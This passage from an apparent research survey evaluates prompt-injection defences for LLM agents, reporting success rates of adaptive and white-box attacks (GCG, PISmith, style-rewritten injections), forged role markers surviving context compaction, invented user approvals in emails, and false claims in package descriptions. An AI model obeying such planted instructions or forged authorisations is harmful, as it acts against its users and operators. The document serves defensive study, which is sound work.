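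On TensorTrust, the control LoRA with reserved tokens let through 7.7% of hijacks when trained on the overlay's data, close to the overlay's 6.4%. Most of the overlay's lead over Meta-SecAlign therefore probably comes from the training examples and the loss, though the comparison with Meta-SecAlign used a different base model.

### Attackers who adapt

PIArena includes an adaptive attack called Strategy, which needs only the defended model's answers. An attacker model rewrites the planted instruction in ten styles, such as an editor's correction or a system update, with five versions of each. If none works, the attack picks one version per style and revises each for up to five rounds. An item can take up to about 100 attempts, but the search stops as soon as a judge model decides that an answer carries out the instruction.

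With so many attempts, even rare mistakes by the judge add up. If it wrongly accepted one harmless answer in a thousand, 100 attempts would produce a false success about 10% of the time, since

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx0.095$$

Penman therefore had a stronger model check every success that PIArena's judge reported, and continued the search whenever the two disagreed. The attack succeeded on 43 of 400 items (10.8%) with the overlay, compared with 97% without it. According to PIArena's judge, the success rate with the overlay was 17.2%. Many of the answers that the stronger model rejected didn't mention the planted instruction.

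SecAlign++, a version of SecAlign that changes the weights, may do slightly better than the overlay. Its ASR on the same three datasets, as measured by PIArena's judge, was 8% to 9%, compared with 13% to 20.5% for the overlay. But the two defences ran on different base models, and Penman couldn't check the attacks that were counted as successes against SecAlign++. These datasets also seem to be among the easier ones to defend, because SecAlign++ averaged 21% over all thirteen in *PIArena*.

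White-box attackers did much better against the overlay. Penman ran GCG for its usual 500 steps on 50 AlpacaFarm items, optimising 20 tokens for each. The attack succeeded on all 50 without the overlay, usually at the first step, and on 36 (72%) with it. In the same test, GCG succeeded on none of 20 items against SecAlign's released Llama-3-8B model. This doesn't show that SecAlign is secure against white-box attackers, since ASTRA succeeded where GCG failed.

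Penman then trained the overlay against an attacker. Searching for real tokens at every training step would take too long, so this attacker changes the embeddings of the planted text directly. It can move each one by up to twice the average length of an embedding, enough to turn any token into any other. The adapters learn to give the clean answer anyway, and the model's weights still don't change. After 300 steps of this training, GCG succeeded on 7 of the 50 items (14%). Chen and colleagues tried a similar attack on embeddings while training a model's weights for SecPO, but did not find it effective.

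The gain came with a small drop in SEP utility, from 93.7% to 93.1% under the original grading rule, and a larger drop in exact reading. The model could still copy ordinary passages and random keys, but its accuracy in copying strings of random vocabulary tokens fell from 92.7% to 28.0%.

Penman also tested another overlay with the same adversarial training against PISmith, a black-box attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and the result was less favourable. With ten attempts per item, the judges from SecOPD counted 83.6% of 1,024 SEP items as broken. Penman read all of these answers and found that the model had followed a planted instruction or false premise on 31.4% of the items. In the other answers counted as broken, the expected word appeared because the model was doing its proper task on text the attacker had written.

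Even the lower figure is well above the 9.0% success rate that Peng and colleagues measured for PISmith against SecOPD. They used a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, but size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because PISmith's success rate was 7.0% against SecPO on Llama-3.1-8B, which is slightly smaller than Penman's model.

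## What a correct label cannot settle

Semantic Overlays, like most of the other defences, depends on the harness to record where each piece of text came from. This was easy in the experiments because the researchers planted the attacks themselves. An assistant in real use handles text whose source is harder to establish. Even a correct label may not determine what the assistant should do with the text.

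### When the harness gets the source wrong

Suppose a customer pastes an email into the chat and asks whether the offer in it is genuine. The harness received the whole message from the customer, so it labels all of it as the user's, including any instruction a stranger wrote in the email. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) explicitly accept this in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, treating whatever users paste into their messages as the users' words.

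A tool's output can also mix sources. The shop's order system might return an order number that its own software generated and a delivery note that a customer typed. If the harness trusts the whole result, any customer can write text that reaches the assistant with a trusted label. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that labelling each field separately solves this only if the developer who connects the tool supplies a meaningful label for every field. The problem is harder for assistants that read a screen. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) proposes masking the regions that strangers can write in, but notes that missing a single region breaks the safety guarantee.

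When a conversation no longer fits in the model's input, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, and every time the summary re-entered the conversation as a user message. A defence that relies on the message's role would therefore treat the whole summary as the user's words, even a sentence that came from a web page.

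Some harnesses also lose information about sources before the summary is written. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examines five that join the conversation into one string and mark each speaker with ordinary text such as "[User]:". An attacker can type the same marker into a file. In these harnesses, 87% to 100% of the time, a forged approval appeared in the summary as something the user had said. This never happened in four harnesses that pass each message's role to the summarising model as a separate field. Changing any markers found in outside text before joining the messages would fix this flaw, but it would not correct the label on the finished summary. Codex is one of the four harnesses that keep roles separate, and its summaries still come back as user messages.

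The harness could instead give the summary the lowest trust level of anything that went into it. Most long conversations contain some outside text, so this would make the customer's own requests untrusted too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, calls this label explosion. Nobody yet knows how to trace which inputs a model's output came from, so a cautious harness has to treat the output as coming from all of them.

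Fei and colleagues avoid the problem by authenticating each user message when it arrives and keeping it word for word through compaction. They built this for a permission system outside the model, but a harness could use the same method with an internal edit. The original user messages would keep their label, and the summary would count as untrusted.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that an ordinary transformer cannot guarantee protection against injections even if every label is correct.

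They consider an input made of trusted instructions $s$ followed by untrusted text $u$, with one embedding table for both. The model gives each possible action a probability, and $C(s,u)$ stands for the probabilities of its control decisions, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. Two untrusted texts are equivalent, $u\equiv u'$, if they have the same meaning for the task and differ only in encoding. For example, one might have unusual characters or a meaningless suffix. The model has Semantic-Faithful Control (SFC) if, for all $s$, $u$ and $u'$,

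$$u\equiv u'\;\Rightarrow\;C(s,u)=C(s,u')$$

The proof has three parts. The first concerns how well anyone could work out a token's source from the vector that represents it. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e=\tfrac12\left(1-\mathrm{TV}\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. With a distance of 0.9, even a perfect classifier is wrong 5% of the time. At the input the distributions must overlap, because "discount" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. For deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume that they do.

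The second part is that the positions where the model makes its control decisions attend to the untrusted text, so the text affects the computation. The third is that a request can be encoded in infinitely many ways, while training covers only a finite number, so correct decisions on the training examples don't guarantee the same decision on a new encoding. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee SFC or perfectly prevent prompt injection.

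In the last step of the proof, the conclusion that SFC fails does not follow from the claim that training cannot guarantee it, because a model may behave correctly on encodings it has never seen. For example, a model that refused every request, however encoded, would satisfy the definition.

SFC is also different from resistance to injections. A model that obeyed the planted sentence in every encoding would have SFC, while a model that never leaked the code would lack it if its probability of refusing moved from 99.9% to 99.8% when the attacker changed the encoding. The argument does support the narrower point that success on any finite set of attacks does not prove a defence secure.

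It is less clear whether the theorem applies to models with source labels. Pant and colleagues exempt models whose source labels cannot be changed by attackers and persist through every layer, and they name ASIDE as an early example. The first part of the proof does fail for ASIDE, because the rotation lets a classifier recover each token's source.

But the exemption seems too generous. ASIDE applies its rotation only at the input, and later layers partly undo it. The other two parts of the proof don't depend on the source being hard to recover. The model still attends to the rotated page when it writes its answer, and it has still learned from a finite set of examples what to do with rotated text. The same is true of ISE, AIR, the learned attention gates and the overlays. White-box attacks on the gates succeeded without changing any labels.

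Pant and colleagues also exempt models whose control decisions cannot attend to any untrusted text, and systems in which separate software authorises tool calls. Both can offer real guarantees, but under the first design the shop's assistant could hardly use the product page.

### Instructions the assistant should follow

A customer might ask the assistant to register her kettle for its warranty by following the steps on the manufacturer's page. The harness would correctly label the page as outside text, but the assistant would still need to follow those steps. CounterSteer had trouble with delegated tasks like this in AgentDojo, and so will any defence that assumes the assistant should never follow instructions in outside text.

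Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, built a benchmark of 89 such tasks for command-line agents. They removed a necessary detail from each user request and put it in something the agent would read during the task, next to an unrelated instruction. In one task, the user wants missing database records recovered. The agent reads in a note that a log file is corrupted and that there should be 11 records. The same note contains an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file.

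The score multiplies two rates. The first is how often an agent completes a task after seeing the necessary detail, counting only tasks it can do with full instructions. The second is how often it ignores the unrelated instruction. GPT-5.5 scored $0.85\times0.27=0.23$ because it usually finished the task but also followed most of the unrelated instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored $0.77\times0.94=0.72$, so a model can learn to be selective.

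Adding a defence mostly made agents less selective. On GPT-5.4 mini, a filter called SIC cut the share of unrelated instructions carried out from 65% to 3%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 36% to 1%. Task Shield, which has the model judge whether each instruction serves the user's goal, reduced the share of unrelated instructions carried out to 7% on the same model, and the agent still completed 33% of tasks. Task Shield did not work as well on the other two models.

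All six defences in that study change the prompt or filter the tool results, so the figures are weak evidence about internal edits. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in. By the paper's count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through, so a defence can do well there by making the agent stick to its original plan and ignore everything else.

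This may be why the attention gates preserved Llama-3.3-70B's performance on AgentDojo but nearly halved the share of AgentDyn tasks the model completed. SecAlign raised that share, so the loss is not inevitable.

The harness could also relabel the warranty page as trusted because the customer asked the assistant to follow it. Security researchers call this endorsement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a fairly safe example, in which an agent sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories and uses the category in its reply. An attacker who controls the email can at worst make the agent choose the wrong category. Instructions on a page are not limited to a fixed set, and endorsing the page also endorses any step a stranger has added. A digital signature could show that the manufacturer wrote the page, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that text from a known source can still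 be unsafe or incorrect.

### Text the assistant has to reproduce

If the shop asks its assistant to translate customer reviews, the assistant should translate the planted sentence too. A low attack success rate does not show whether it did. Hermon and colleagues' test distinguishes between executing a planted question, processing it, and ignoring it. They define security as the share of outputs that do not execute the question, and fidelity as the share that do not ignore it.

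The tests covered 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting on 1,168 examples of counting, extraction, translation and editing. No combination scored high on both fidelity and security. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was 47.8%. SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. The table shows how different defences affected the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

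| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Executed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because an output can both execute and process the question, or do none of the three. With ASIDE, at least 30% of outputs did none of the three, compared with about 6% for SecAlign. These outputs include refusals, wrong counts and off-topic answers. This is consistent with the trouble Shilov and colleagues had with ASIDE on GPT-OSS-20B, where the model misread emails.

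SecAlign, which trains the weights, therefore did better here than either internal edit at both resisting the question and processing it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ASIDE, which trains without attack examples. The study also leaves out the attention gates, CounterSteer and Semantic Overlays. With Penman's overlay, the model could still quote marked passages exactly, so some edits may preserve more of a model's ability to process marked text.

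Further training can recover much of what SecAlign loses. Hermon and colleagues trained the 8B SecAlign model with DPO, using preferences that ranked processing above ignoring and ignoring above executing. On held-out editing tasks, the share of questions processed rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, while the share executed stayed at about 1%. Gates and overlays could be trained on the same preferences.

The loss of fidelity was larger in a test with tools, where the 70B model with SecAlign had 98.0% security but only 31.7% fidelity, compared with 72.2% and 44.0% without SecAlign. All these attacks were static, so the study does not show how an adaptive attacker would affect fidelity.

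How much fidelity to give up depends on what each error costs. If a suspicious passage is an attack with probability $\alpha$, dropping it is the better choice when

$$\alpha>\frac{C_{\mathrm{fid}}}{C_{\mathrm{fid}}+C_{\mathrm{sec}}}$$

where $C_{\mathrm{fid}}$ is the cost of losing a harmless passage and $C_{\mathrm{sec}}$ is the cost of obeying an attack. If a leaked code costs the shop 99 times as much as a missing sentence, the assistant should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translation service with the opposite costs, the threshold is 99%. The harness can supply the source of a passage, but the operator has to supply these costs.

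### False data without an instruction

The shop's assistant may apply the discount code once a staff member has approved an order. A customer could write "discount approved by the manager" in the delivery note. That sentence contains no instruction, so the customer can get the discount even if the harness labels it as data and the model treats it as data.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack on payments. A user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a false "Correction" entry in the transaction data changes the total. The invented bill that beat CounterSteer in AgentDojo's banking tasks and the changed arguments in Russinovich's tests work in much the same way.

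Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested how well false statements work on their own. A coding agent had to choose between two software packages. The publisher of one had added a false statement to its description, such as that the rival package was no longer developed. The agent chose the package with the false statement in all 72 pairs. In one pair, the rival had been updated 14 months more recently and had 69 times as many weekly downloads.

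Louck and colleagues then labeled the source of every description in words, by presenting it as a statement by its publisher. The agent repeated the attribution in its reasoning but still chose the attacker's package all 72 times. Across thirteen other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, ranging from none for some models to almost all for others.

Applying a rule based on the label worked much better than showing the label to the model. The rule lets publishers make claims about their own packages but not about a competitor's. When the rule was used to decide which descriptions to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. It can't detect lies that a publisher tells about its own package.

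Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well any system can reject false records from their text alone. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a permission system accepts a value, such as an account number, when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then

$$p_L-p_A\le\mathrm{TV}(P_L,P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. If the attacker's invoice looks just like a real one, the right-hand side is zero, so the system accepts both equally often. Correct source labels don't help if real and forged invoices arrive through the same tool, because both get the same label. As *Utility Under Attack* (2026) puts it in the context of agents' memories, a trust level reflects the channel a text arrived on, and an untrusted text may be perfectly accurate.

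Labels do help when the user has supplied the value. In one experiment, the user had named the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one as plain data. The permission system accepted the attacker's account in 91% of cases when it worked from a summary of the conversation, but never when it worked from the user's own words. If the user had asked the agent to pay whichever account the notice gave, the user's words would not have identified the correct account.

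### Whether agents will always fall for injections

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generalise this problem using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate or not depending on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it contains and under what conditions it is allowed. An attacker can supply a false value for any of these, such as an approval that nobody gave. The agent will sometimes carry out an attack if it believes such claims, but it can't reject them all without sometimes ignoring a real approval.

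Their theorem states this exactly. Take two situations that look the same to the agent, where an action is right in one and wrong in the other. The agent must act with the same probability $p$ in both. It then makes a mistake with probability $p$ in the attack and $1-p$ in the legitimate case, and

$$p+(1-p)=1$$

so at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more.

Another test of the idea used an email assistant. The user had asked only for something like a summary, and the attacker wanted the assistant to send an email. An attacker model wrote emails claiming that the user had already agreed, and revised them after each failure, with three runs of up to 15 rounds per scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the email the attacker wanted in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message from the user.

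Training against injections did not help with claims of prior authorisation. In a separate test with fixed emails that made such claims, Llama-3.3-70B sent an unauthorised reply 54.0% of the time, and the SecAlign version did so 88.2% of the time.

The theorem applies only if the two situations look the same, and a harness can often make them look different. When an email contains an invented message from the user, the label shows that the user did not type it in the current conversation. The harness could search the user's sent mail to find out whether the user wrote it earlier. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a trusted check like this removes the ambiguity, and that their theorem does not prove that every deployment has such ambiguity. Their case for "always" is an informal argument that attackers can invent endless kinds of claims while each check covers only some of them.

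The best reply is that software outside the model can judge these claims instead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as untrusted and having separate software check every action against a policy before it happens. The shop could keep the discount code out of the prompt and have its checkout software apply the discount only when the order database contains a staff approval. Neither an invented approval nor a demand for the code would then get a customer the discount, so this one check covers both boundaries.

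That works because the shop's rule is narrow and the approval is recorded somewhere the attacker can't write. A request such as "deal with my email" has no ready-made policy, and the paper lists how to derive a reliable policy from ordinary language as an open problem. Li and colleagues found that existing systems of this kind, including CaMeL and Progent, lost much of their utility on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. The dilemma that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe remains for such tasks.

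### Who can use internal edits

A shop that uses a model through a company's API sends messages with roles and gets text back. It cannot add any of these defences itself because it has no access to the embeddings, the attention scores, the KV cache or the residual stream. ISE, AIR and ASIDE also need retrained weights. Only the provider, or an operator that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers, can install an edit. All eight defended models that Hermon and colleagues tested have open weights.

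A provider that added an edit would also have to let its customers label the sources of text within a message. One role per message isn't enough when, for example, an order record contains a delivery note written by a stranger. Servers that reuse cached keys and values for repeated text would need to store marked and unmarked copies separately, because most of these edits change what is cached.

OpenAI's papers on its instruction hierarchy, from Wallace and colleagues in 2024 to Guo and colleagues in 2026, describe training models to follow it. They do not show whether the company also edits internal states in its products, and a customer who sees only the model's answers would have little way to tell.
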